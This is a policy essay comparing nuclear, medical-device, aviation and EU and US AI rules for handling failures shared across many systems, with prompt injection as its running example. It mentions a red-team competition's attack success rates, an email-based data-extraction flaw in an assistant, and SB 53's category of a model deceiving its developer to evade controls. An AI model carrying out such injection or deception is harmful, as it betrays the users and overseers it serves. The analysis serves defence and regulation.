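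The rule, 10 CFR 50.62, sets different requirements for different designs. Pressurised-water reactors, for example, must have equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine if the scram fails, and this equipment must be of a different kind from the normal shutdown system. This remedy does not require anyone to find every cause that could disable the normal system. Restrictions that ordinary software places on an AI assistant have the same advantage.

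The rule on the loss of all alternating current, 10 CFR 50.63, developed in a similar way. A risk study of two plants found that this accident could be an important part of the total risk at one of them. Operators' experience also raised doubts about the diesel generators that supply emergency power. The NRC listed the issue as unresolved in 1979 and settled it with a rule in June 1988. The industry had argued that the power grid and the plants' own supplies were already reliable enough. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*, the NRC needed more than a decade to overcome these objections.

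### The charge of delay

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, investigated the programme for two years in the 1990s. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* accuses the NRC of leaving serious problems unsolved for nearly twenty years to please the industry. By POGO's count, 76 high-priority improvements were still missing across at least 62 plants, and the NRC had not yet verified another 389 that operators claimed to have made. Of 62 high-priority generic issues since 1984, the agency had closed 33 without adding a requirement.

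Part of the dispute is about the word "resolved". The NRC considered an issue resolved once it had set a requirement or guidance, or documented a decision that no change was warranted, even if plants had not yet changed anything. POGO thinks this usage misleads the public, and one of its examples supports the complaint. After a pipe break, debris can clog the strainers through which pumps draw water to cool the core. The NRC had declared emergency sump performance resolved about eleven years before POGO wrote, but the problem had reappeared four times since. According to the agency's 2018 brochure, which lists clogged strainers as an example of a generic issue, plants installed larger strainers.

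The 33 issues closed without a requirement are weaker evidence. A careful inquiry should sometimes conclude that a suspected danger is small, and if every issue ended in a rule, the inquiry would look like a formality. The NRC had noticed the same pattern but concluded that its staff had spent resources on many issues that led to no safety improvement, so it raised the thresholds for working on an issue. The 33 closures could reflect either a timid regulator or one that chose too many issues to study, and finding out which would require re-examining each decision.

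Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman, also put some of the blame on the industry. In remarks quoted by POGO, he said the industry first denied the problem of faulty motor-operated valves without investigating it, which forced the NRC to spend time and resources proving that it existed. He was not responding to POGO, but the behavior he described could cause long delays even with a determined regulator, because the companies that had to pay for the remedy also held much of the information that would show whether it was necessary.

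### The programme in 2026

Federal law still requires the programme, but it has little to do. The NRC's *Generic Issues in Regulatory Office Implementation*, updated on 27 August 2026, lists no issues in the final stage. In its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, the NRC told Congress that there were no generic issues at all between April and September 2025. The NRC may have settled most of the serious problems of an ageing group of reactors. Other programmes could also be handling some problems, which the entry criteria would then exclude from this one.

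On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its licensing rules, following a May 2025 executive order. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in 553 pages, and the agency hopes to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year. The major provisions summarized in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* include reactor siting, emergency planning, alternatives to fixed technical criteria, and changes that plants may make without prior approval. None of them changes the Generic Issues Program. The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

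Two of the measures could nevertheless affect how the agency handles shared failures. The NRC could no longer order a change to certified design information just to increase standardisation, which would make it harder to keep plants alike so that they can share remedies. It could still impose requirements when a safety problem emerges. Renewed licences could also last up to 40 years, up from 20 now. In the formula from the 1980s, a longer remaining life raises T, so the same remedy would prevent more harm for its cost. Longer licences are a reason to keep a working programme for generic issues, even if the programme has no issues at present.

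### Reports about AI

Two articles of the EU AI Act require companies to report some AI failures. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so national authorities will probably receive few reports under Article 73 before then.

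California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents.

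Apart from that case of deception, these laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. If the NRC had waited for harm, its record of the shutdown problem would have started with Salem in 1983 rather than Epler in 1969. The successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition took place in a test and hurt nobody, so probably neither law would have required a report. But they are some of the best evidence that prompt injection is a shared failure.

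*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI before they cause harm. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Because some flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), carry over between developers' models, a coordinating centre would pass each report on to everyone it may concern.

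The centre is the most important part for shared failures. A researcher who finds an attack on one model may not know which others it works on, and has little reason to contact nine developers. The developer who receives the report has little reason to warn its competitors. After the Gray Swan competition, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the data for all the models, but that arrangement covered only one competition. A permanent centre would need rules on secrecy, because a report sent to twenty companies before any of them has a defence could easily leak to attackers.

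Outside reports would complement developers' own reports, not replace them. Nuclear plant operators were the first to identify all 16 significant events that the NRC reported for 1993, according to a government audit that POGO quotes. AI developers likewise see far more of what their systems do than any outsider can. But a developer can't easily tell whether a rival's system has the same problem, whereas a researcher who tests several models can find out in an afternoon.

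### Single flaws and types of weakness

Software security has long had separate catalogues for flaws in particular products and for the types of mistake behind them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists the individual flaws, such as CVE-2025-32711, which could let an attacker extract a company's data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending the company an email. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types. SQL injection is CWE-89, and prompt injection has been CWE-1427 since 2024, under the name "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains CWE and helps run CVE.

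An investigator of AI incidents needs to classify failures both individually and by cause, and the two catalogues together allow this. CVE generally gives separate numbers to vulnerabilities that developers can fix independently, so Microsoft can resolve its case by repairing its own flaw. CWE-1427 describes a cause, the mixing of outside data with the developer's instructions in one prompt. A CVE entry can cite its CWE type, so anyone can count the products that have shown the same weakness. A regulator could use this count to spot a shared failure, much as the NRC's staff look for patterns in event reports.

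The catalogues have gaps when applied to AI. An assistant that overstates the safe dose of a drug endangers patients without any attacker, so the error is not a security vulnerability and would normally get no CVE number. Prompt injection is also hard to catalogue as a series of separate flaws. A vendor can block one route by which a malicious email reaches a company's data, but the model's underlying weakness remains, and every new product built on the model may need its own entry.

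Even with a perfect classification, people would still have to decide what to do. MITRE publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, based on how often they occur in CVE records and how severe the cases are. The list resembles the NRC's old ranking of issues, except that no authority has to resolve the top-ranked weaknesses or explain why it will not.

### Deciding whether a rule is needed

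AI has no working counterpart to assessment, the middle stage of the nuclear procedure. No public body appears to have the job of deciding whether a reported AI failure is common and serious enough for a general rule, and then either starting work on the rule or publishing its reasons for not doing so. SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries of incident reports from 2027, and although these can reveal a pattern, they do not oblige anyone to respond. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office if a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but the alert leads to an inquiry into that particular model. CAISI can study failures across developers, as it did with the Gray Swan data, but it cannot impose requirements on them.

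It would not be hard to start. Prompt injection would clear most of the NRC's seven criteria:

- It affects many systems and is technical.
- It is reasonably well defined, since CWE has an entry for it.
- Companies that deploy assistants can act on it, and a rule could limit an assistant's privileges.
- It can affect public safety where an assistant controls something dangerous or handles medical records, though not where it books meeting rooms.
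- Several bodies are working on guidance, so an official might argue that other programmes already cover it.

The hardest criterion for an AI authority to meet would be that it can estimate the risk. Using the NRC's formula, it could count the affected systems (N) and estimate the cost of the remedy (C). It could measure how often attacks succeed in a competition, but F also depends on how often attackers try in ordinary use, and D depends on what they take or damage when they succeed. The NRC based its estimates where possible on operators' reports of events at a known number of plants. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many sessions an assistant has handled, so the authority could not calculate a rate even from a complete list of successful attacks.

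The NRC seldom had to decide what the remaining life T should cover. A reactor might have 20 years left, but a release of a model might have six months, and almost no remedy will look worthwhile if an authority counts only the current release. T could be many years if the authority also counts later releases that will probably have the same weakness. The longer period seems right for prompt injection, because the cause lies in how language models read text. It may be too long for a false drug dose that one model learned from its training data, since the next release may not repeat the error.

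An authority that waited for good estimates of all these numbers would probably not have them before the next type of model arrived. The NRC's experience suggests starting with a rough system of four broad priority levels, published assumptions, and a review whenever better data come in. Its staff gave uncertain issues the highest priority that was reasonably consistent with the evidence. Doing the same for AI would create a great deal of work at first, and some of it would end in a decision to do nothing, as it did for POGO's 33 issues.

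### Writing the rules

People are already working on the last stage, although they started without an assessment of which failures matter most. In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on security overlays for AI. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of technology or use. The paper proposes overlays for five cases: generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI, a single AI agent, several agents working together, and the development of AI systems.

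Overlays are a practical way to write a general rule because they build on the catalogue, which already requires that a user or program have only the privileges it needs. An overlay for agents could apply this requirement to an assistant that reads strangers' email, putting into effect the principle that David C favours. Sorting by type of use also separates an agent that can run commands from a program that only predicts loan defaults. However, a failure common to several uses appears in several overlays, and their authors have to keep the answers consistent.

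The EU has tried to write rules for a much larger class, and it has fallen behind schedule. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that companies could follow to show that their high-risk systems comply with the AI Act. The standards were to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the deadline of the end of April 2025. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, it cited the missing standards as a main reason. The new dates for these duties are 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 and, for AI embedded in products, 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

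A delay of 12 to 16 months is short compared with the fifteen years of the shutdown rule, but the EU had arranged the steps in a riskier order. The AI Act fixed the date by which companies had to comply before anyone had written the technical detail. When the standards were late, the legislators could either enforce duties that companies did not know how to meet or move the date. Between 1983 and 1999, the NRC normally counted the time for compliance from when a requirement or guidance was issued. Plants then had two refuelling outages to make the changes, and at most three years.

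## Using a general rule in the review of one system

A general rule's legal effect determines how much it changes an individual review. The rule can bind everyone in the review, so that nobody may reopen what it settles. It can create a presumption that a system following the rule is compliant, which holds until an authority shows otherwise. Or it can set only a minimum and leave the developer to prove that its product works. US reactor licensing, the EU AI Act and US medical device law each illustrate one of these effects.

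### Certified reactor designs

Under the NRC's older procedure, a company obtained a construction permit and later an operating licence for each plant, and the NRC reviewed the design both times. Since April 1989, a reactor vendor has also been able to ask the NRC to certify a design by regulation before anyone has chosen a site. According to the NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), the purpose was to resolve safety issues early and make plants safer through standardisation.

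A company that wants to build the reactor then refers to the certified design in its application. *Finality of standard design certifications* (eCFR) requires the Commission to treat whatever it resolved in the certification as resolved for that plant. If a neighbour of the planned plant argues that the emergency pumps are too weak, and the certification covers the pumps, the licensing board will not hear the argument. The board can hear an argument that the local river gets warmer than the design assumes, because the certification did not examine that river.

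The applicant also has to keep to the certified design unless the NRC grants an exemption. Before granting one, the NRC must weigh the special circumstances against any safety lost by making the plants less alike. Objectors can contest the exemption at the licensing hearing. Under its own rules, the NRC can change a certification only through a new rulemaking with public comment, and only on one of seven grounds, such as adequate protection of the public or a material error in the certified information. The change then applies to every plant that uses the design, except where an earlier exemption or order has made it irrelevant.

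By 2007 the NRC had certified four designs. Utilities have built only one of them in the United States, the AP1000, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A rarely used certification costs as much to produce as a popular one, so it may not break even.

Finality also depends on someone continuing to look for mistakes outside the individual review. NRC's *Foundation for the Adequacy of the Licensing Bases* (1991) makes this argument about old plants applying to renew their licences. The NRC decided to review the effects of ageing but not to recheck the plants against all current requirements, because it could change a plant's requirements at any time. It relied on operators' event reports, inspections and the generic issues programme to show when a change was needed. A binding rule for AI systems would need similar sources of information, or an error in it could survive every review.

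### Deciding common questions once

In 1983, the US Supreme Court twice approved the use of a general rule in individual reviews. One case, *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, concerned a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. The rule required licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity into the environment, so waste storage could not count against any plant. The environmental group argued that this assumption hid serious uncertainty.

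The Court upheld the rule unanimously. Every reactor's waste will go to the same kind of repository, so the question does not vary from plant to plant. A single answer avoids repeated litigation and keeps decisions consistent. The Court also held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It found it sufficient that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainty and used cautious estimates elsewhere in the same rule.

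In *Heckler v. Campbell*, a former hotel maid, Carmen Campbell, had applied for disability benefits because of a bad back and high blood pressure. Officials had to decide what work she could still do and whether enough jobs of that kind existed. They answered the second question with a table, set by regulation, that gave a result for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience. Under these rules, she was not disabled. A lower court wanted the government to name specific jobs she could do.

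The Supreme Court disagreed. The law entitled Campbell to a hearing on her own abilities, but the number of jobs in the national economy is the same for every claimant with her qualifications, so experts need not testify about it at each hearing. She could still present evidence about herself and argue that the table did not fit her case.

The two decisions support using a general rule when a question is common to all the cases, and *Heckler* also requires that people be able to show how their own case differs. The common answer may still be wrong. More than forty years after *Baltimore Gas*, the United States still has no permanent repository for spent reactor fuel, so nobody has been able to test the assumption against experience.

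### Presumption under the EU AI Act

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a CV screener that follows a cybersecurity standard gains no presumption about human oversight. The presumption gives providers a reason to follow standards, but they may prove compliance in some other way.

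A national market surveillance authority can rebut the presumption. If it has reason to think a system presents a risk, it can evaluate the system and require corrections, and Article 79 expressly covers cases where the fault lies in the standard. Under Article 82, it can act even against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, and the Commission may then restrict the standard or withdraw it from the list. An NRC licensing board has much less freedom, because it cannot set aside part of a certification even if it finds a mistake there.

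Nobody has tested the presumption on high-risk AI yet, because the duties have not taken effect. An inspector with little time will probably look harder at systems that don't follow a standard. The presumption is meant to have this effect, but a flaw in the standard would then get less attention in the systems that share it.

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Articles 53 and 55 allow a developer to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard creates a presumption of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. They all have the same legal duties, but a developer that does not sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned such developers to expect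 more requests for information. It has told signatories that it will concentrate on whether they keep to the code and may take their commitments into account when it sets fines.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, decides whether a developer's reliance on the code is justified. It can demand documents and evaluate the model. A company that builds on the model can file a complaint with the AI Office. In practice, the code may protect signatories nearly as well as a presumption would, because the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a text it had approved.

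### Triage software for scans

US medical device law combines rules for a type of device with evidence about each product. Triage software, for example, examines scans as they join a hospital's queue for radiologists to read, and alerts doctors to those that look urgent. It does not mark the suspicious spot or remove any scan from the queue.

This class began with one product, ContaCT, which looks for signs of a blocked artery in the brain. Its maker, Viz.ai, asked the FDA to classify it in September 2017. New kinds of device automatically fall into class III, which requires the strictest form of approval, but in February 2018 the FDA put ContaCT in class II and set special controls for the whole type, which it added to its regulations in 2020 as 21 CFR 892.2080. Later products can take a shorter route to market, called 510(k) clearance, if they are substantially equivalent to one already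 on sale.

FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists five risks for this type of software. For all five, it prescribes the same controls, certain tests and labelling, without specifying which. The table below pairs each risk with the controls that address it most directly.

| Risk | Tests and documents | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses an urgent scan and treatment comes late | Results for the software on its own | Accuracy, with the statistical uncertainty |
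| Alerts push other patients' scans back | Evidence of effective triage, such as faster review of flagged scans | Results on triage effectiveness |
| Staff use it for the wrong patients or with incompatible scanners | Enough test cases from each important group of patients and type of imaging | Intended patients, compatible scanners and settings |
| The software fails, or gives late or wrong results | Hazard analysis and system tests with pass/fail criteria | Situations in which it may fail |
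| Doctors treat the alert as a diagnosis | Description of how the output affects patient care | Intended users, their training and operating instructions |

The rule establishes what can go wrong and what kind of evidence a maker must provide, but each maker still has to produce that evidence for its own product. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared a2z-Abdo-Triage for ten findings on abdominal scans, including appendicitis and stones in the ureter. ContaCT's results on brain arteries don't show how well another program finds appendicitis. The maker of the new product has to choose a suitable measure of performance, fix the test protocol beforehand, and include enough patients from each important group to estimate accuracy for that group.

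The controls deal least well with the delay to other patients. Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If the software moves the last scan to the front, that patient's wait falls by 54 minutes, while the other nine patients each wait six minutes longer, also 54 minutes in total. This is worthwhile if the flagged patient is having a stroke, but if the alert is false, the others wait longer for no benefit. The regulation gives faster review of flagged scans as an example of effective triage, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure how long the other patients wait.

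False alerts can be common even in a useful product. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA clearances, describes a program for screening mammograms that flags 6.37% of them and catches 84.4% of cancers. That is about 64 flagged mammograms per 1,000. If five of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, only about four of those 64 mammograms show it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the other women would wait, which varies by clinic.

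The evidence on individual systems also falls well short of proving that patients do better. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or returns to hospital. The study relied on published papers and registered trials, so it would have missed unpublished tests that companies submitted to the FDA. Even so, companies that must meet a special control on accuracy and speed will mostly produce evidence of those two things.

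### The petition to drop individual clearance

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to remove the individual review from this arrangement for experienced manufacturers. The petition covered four types of radiology software, including triage. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company with one earlier clearance under the regulation for triage software would have been able to sell further products of that type without a new 510(k), provided that it monitored them after release and met conditions on transparency and training.

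The company argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. On this view, slow clearance harms patients who would have benefited from the software. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements to old ones. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, also opposed the exemption, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

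The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Its most telling evidence came from its own files, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one category of this software, the agency had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, and in each case the reasons included deficient performance tests or results. Many of these applicants already had a clearance for similar software, so an earlier clearance was evidently a poor guide to whether the next application would be sound.

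The holds show that reviewers regularly found gaps that the special controls alone had not prevented. They don't prove that the products were dangerous. All of the products later won clearance, and some companies may have misjudged which tests the FDA wanted, a problem that clearer guidance could fix.

The petition and the FDA also disagreed about whether radiologists could readily detect an unsafe change before it causes harm, which is one of the factors the FDA considers when deciding whether to exempt a class II device type. The petition argued that they can, because they see the same images as the software. The FDA answered that a radiologist often can't tell a true alert from a false one on a mammogram until the patient has had a biopsy. In February 2026, the FDA proposed exempting device types that include blood pressure cuffs, porcelain teeth, and electronic stethoscopes without algorithms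 (Federal Register, 2026).

Individual clearance remains the rule for radiology AI, but the FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change plans, which let them make listed changes without a new review. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, including those built on another company's model, and invited comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance.

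### People who had no part in the rule

A binding rule can be unfair to people who learn of it only when a system affects them. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, makes this complaint about reactors. Objectors usually care about the plant near their homes, and they may not hear of a rulemaking that finished years earlier until they try to object and find that it already settled the issue they want to raise.

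The usual reply is that they can ask for a waiver. Under 10 CFR 2.335, a party to a licensing case may argue that special circumstances make the rule unsuitable there. If the party makes a plausible initial case, the licensing board passes the request to the Commission. Since a 2005 decision on the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC has required four things:

- Applying the rule would not serve the purpose for which the NRC adopted it.
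- The NRC did not consider the circumstances when it made the rule.
- The circumstances are unique to the plant and not common to a large class of plants.
- The waiver is necessary to reach a significant safety problem.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule excused plants from analysing ways to limit severe accidents when they renewed their licences, if the agency had already considered the matter for them. When the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania applied for renewal, the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the Commission to waive the rule, arguing that Limerick's analysis, from 1989, was out of date. The Commission refused in 2013 because the group had not shown circumstances unique to Limerick, but it told its staff to treat the group's information as comments on the plant's environmental review. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2016.

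Waivers thus help only people whose case is unusual, not those who think the rule is wrong for everyone. The more plants an error in the rule affects, the harder it is to raise in the review of any one plant, because that plant's case is less unusual. This restriction makes some sense, since a board that heard the same argument at every plant would lose the benefit of having a rule. Objectors can instead petition the NRC to change the rule, but the shutdown rule took fifteen years, and the plant near them could be running long before the agency finished.

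The reply works better in *Heckler*, where every claimant had a hearing on her own case. People affected by AI systems will often have nothing comparable. A job applicant rejected by a CV screener may not know that software was involved, let alone which standard it followed. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a hearing or to a ruling on the standard.

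An authority could reduce the problem by treating a refused waiver as a report of a possible shared failure. If five objectors are refused waivers because their circumstances are not unique, the refusals are evidence that the rule may be wrong for many systems. Someone outside the individual reviews should then have to examine the rule and publish an answer by a fixed date.

### Prompt injection under each form

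Suppose an assistant reads a company's email and pays its invoices, and an authority adopts the principle that David C favours. While the assistant processes a stranger's text, it may then do only what the stranger would be allowed to do. The table shows how the work would divide under each legal effect.

| Effect of the rule | What it settles | What the reviewer still tests |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Language models can mistake data for instructions, and every assistant in the class needs the limit | Whether the assistant is in the class, and whether the limit works for all its tools |
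| Presumption | An assistant that follows the standard counts as compliant, as far as the standard goes | Whether it really follows the standard, and any sign that it is unsafe anyway |
| Minimum plus individual proof | Every assistant needs the limit, and its developer must test it by a set method | How often attacks succeed against this assistant, and what they could achieve |

Under a binding rule, a developer could not escape the limit by claiming that its model is unusually good at ignoring planted instructions. This would save reviewers a lot of argument. But a developer that invented a model that really did keep instructions and data apart would have a good case for a waiver, because nobody considered such a model when writing the rule. Once other developers copied the design, their circumstances would no longer be unique, and the authority would have to amend the rule.

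A presumption would be easier to correct. If the standard covered text in emails but not text in images, an attacker could hide an instruction in a scanned invoice. An authority that discovered this gap could act against the assistant even though its developer had followed the standard. It could also report the gap so that the standards body could correct the standard for everyone. Until then, other assistants would keep the presumption for everything the standard does cover.

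Individual proof fits the evidence on prompt injection best, because models differ so much. In the Gray Swan competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against the strongest model to 8.5% against the weakest. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 138 attempts against the strongest model for an even chance of at least one success, and eight against the weakest. A reviewer could not copy these rates and would have to test the assistant with its own instructions and tools. As with radiology software, a good result for the developer's previous assistant would not be enough.

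Even 138 attempts are not many for someone who can send emails automatically. The reviewer should therefore also assume that an attack has succeeded and test what happens next. A tester can bypass the model, send the payment tool an order to pay a stranger's account, and check whether the software refuses.

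## Individual systems while no general rule exists

The US rule on failed reactor shutdowns took fifteen years to write, and utilities kept applying for licences throughout. The NRC knew about the shared failure but could not yet tell anyone how to fix it, and it still had to answer each applicant. AI developers are in much the same position with prompt injection and, since the summer of 2026, with test agents that have attacked real organisations.

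Whoever has to decide about a single system in the meantime has four options:

- proceed as if nobody had found the problem
- proceed with temporary safeguards
- restrict the system to some users, uses or levels of power
- stop the whole class until there is a remedy

A rough calculation helps to compare them. Let b be the weekly benefit of running the class, λ (lambda) the expected number of serious incidents per week without safeguards, and H the harm from one incident. A temporary safeguard costs k per week and prevents a share s of the incidents. Running the class with the safeguard is better than stopping it if

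b − k > (1 − s)λH

Suppose, with invented figures, that the class brings $2 million of benefit a week and has a $50 million incident every ten weeks on average. The expected harm is $5 million a week, so stopping the class is better than running it without a safeguard. If a safeguard costs $0.3 million a week and prevents 80% of incidents, the expected harm falls to $1 million a week and the class should keep running. If it prevents only half of them, the expected harm is $2.5 million a week and the class should stop. At this cost, the safeguard must prevent more than about 66% of incidents for running the class to be better than stopping it.

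Because the safeguard is new, usually nobody has measured s by the time the decision is due. The decision therefore depends heavily on who has to show that s is high enough and how convincing their evidence must be.

### Licensing a reactor with an open question

In 1961 the US Supreme Court allowed the nuclear regulator to issue construction permits before it had reached a final conclusion on safety, so utilities could start building while generic questions were still open. On 23 November 1977, in a case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board set a condition for this. The staff's safety report on a plant had to explain how each significant unresolved generic question related to the operation of that reactor, and the public had to be able to follow the explanation without looking up other documents.

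Schwencer (1981), in *Request for Additional Information Regarding the Status of Unresolved Safety Issues*, reproduces the passage. It gives three considerations, any of which might justify going ahead:

1. The problem has already been solved for this reactor.
2. There is a reasonable basis for expecting a satisfactory solution before the reactor starts.
3. The problem will not affect safety until the reactor has run for several years, and there will be other ways to protect the public if it is still unsolved by then.

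The appeal board extended the principle to operating licences in 1978, in a case about Virginia's North Anna plant. According to NRC (2000), a staff digest of the agency's case law, nobody may disregard an unresolved issue in a licensing case merely because it is also generic. The applicant needs "some explanation why construction or operation can proceed" without an overall solution. The digest adds that this explanation may be harder to give for an operating licence than for a construction permit. One obvious reason is that an applicant with a finished plant can no longer point to the years of construction as time in which somebody may find a solution.

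Under these decisions, an open generic issue did not block a licence, but failing to discuss it could. Of the four options, the NRC ruled out simply proceeding.

The digest also describes when a licensing board should hear arguments about a generic issue. Normally it should not if the issue is, or is about to become, the subject of a general rulemaking. In a 1982 case about the Catawba plant, however, the board considered the timing. It might need to hear the issue to make its safety findings if the plant might start before the rule was ready, but otherwise there was normally no safety reason to hear it. AI models nearly always reach the market before a rule is ready, so on this reasoning the review of each model would usually have to deal with the shared failure.

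In his letter, Schwencer asked the owner of the Perry plant in Ohio to describe, for each of 12 unresolved issues, its investigations, its interim measures, and what it would do if the investigations did not produce the expected result. He enclosed the NRC staff's own assessment of the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, which covered 12 open issues, including failed shutdowns and the loss of all alternating current. For 11 of them, the staff found reasonable assurance that Grand Gulf could operate safely before the issue was settled. They had not finished reviewing the twelfth, about forces in the pool of water that receives steam from the relief valves, and promised a supplement. The assessment also mentions that the NRC reduced the permitted power of boiling-water reactors in 1975 because of wear in the boxes around their fuel.

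If no party contested an issue, a licensing board was not supposed to examine the substance of these explanations. It only had to see that the staff's treatment was "at least plausible" and would, if true, justify operation. In North Anna itself, parts of the safety report were so brief that the appeal board had to search the rest of the record to satisfy itself that the staff had looked at the issues. Bill Shields told the commissioners this at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Discussion of Sua Sponte Review Standards* (1978). He also pointed out that if a board let an issue pass at the construction stage because no fix existed, and nobody contested the operating licence, no board might ever look at the issue again.

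The 1980 law journal note *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* gives a worse example. In the Yellow Creek case, the staff avoided the River Bend requirement for most generic issues by classifying them as not significant enough for safety, and the board accepted this. The board objected that the staff had not properly described the shutdown problem, but then supplied the definition itself from a 1973 report, although an NRC study published in April 1978 had cast doubt on the reliability of existing shutdown systems.

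The note's most serious charge concerns Three Mile Island. The NRC's advisory committee had recommended further study of the causes and likely course of various accidents before the plant's second unit began commercial operation. The staff removed the question from the licensing process by calling it generic. The unit's core partly melted in March 1979. The study might not have prevented the accident, but the staff had used the "generic" label as a reason not to examine the problem at that plant, which the North Anna decision forbids.

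None of this makes licensing with an open issue wrong in principle. According to the note, this is acceptable where the danger is clear, can be confined, and has been examined for its effect on the whole plant. The River Bend requirement imposed little burden and put the reasons in writing, where critics could find them. But a plausible explanation shows only that somebody believes the safeguards are good enough. It does not measure s in the earlier calculation.

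### Grounding an aircraft type

Aviation authorities can act on a whole class much faster. Under the US regulation *Airworthiness Directives* (eCFR, 2002), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The directive can require inspections, limit operation or order repairs. Anyone who flies an aircraft that doesn't meet the directive commits a violation on every flight.

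A directive still applies if the owner has modified the aircraft in the area it addresses. An owner who wants to deal with the danger in another way has to propose it to the FAA and wait for approval. This makes sense for a class whose members differ slightly, because modifying an aircraft doesn't by itself remove it from the class, but its owner can still seek approval for a good alternative.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an authority can move from one option to another. After a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing's analysis showed that a falsely high reading from a single sensor could make the flight control system push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), dated 7 November, warned that crews could have difficulty controlling the aircraft and might hit the ground. AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max* reports that the aircraft could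 keep flying and that operators had three days to add a procedure for such cases to their manuals. The FAA chose to proceed with a temporary safeguard that depended on pilots recognising the fault and responding correctly.

Two days after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all flights of the two affected models. EASA's emergency airworthiness directive, *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), acknowledged that the exact causes of an accident were still under investigation. The FAA at first reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe. It grounded the type on 13 March, after authorities in dozens of countries had already done so, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

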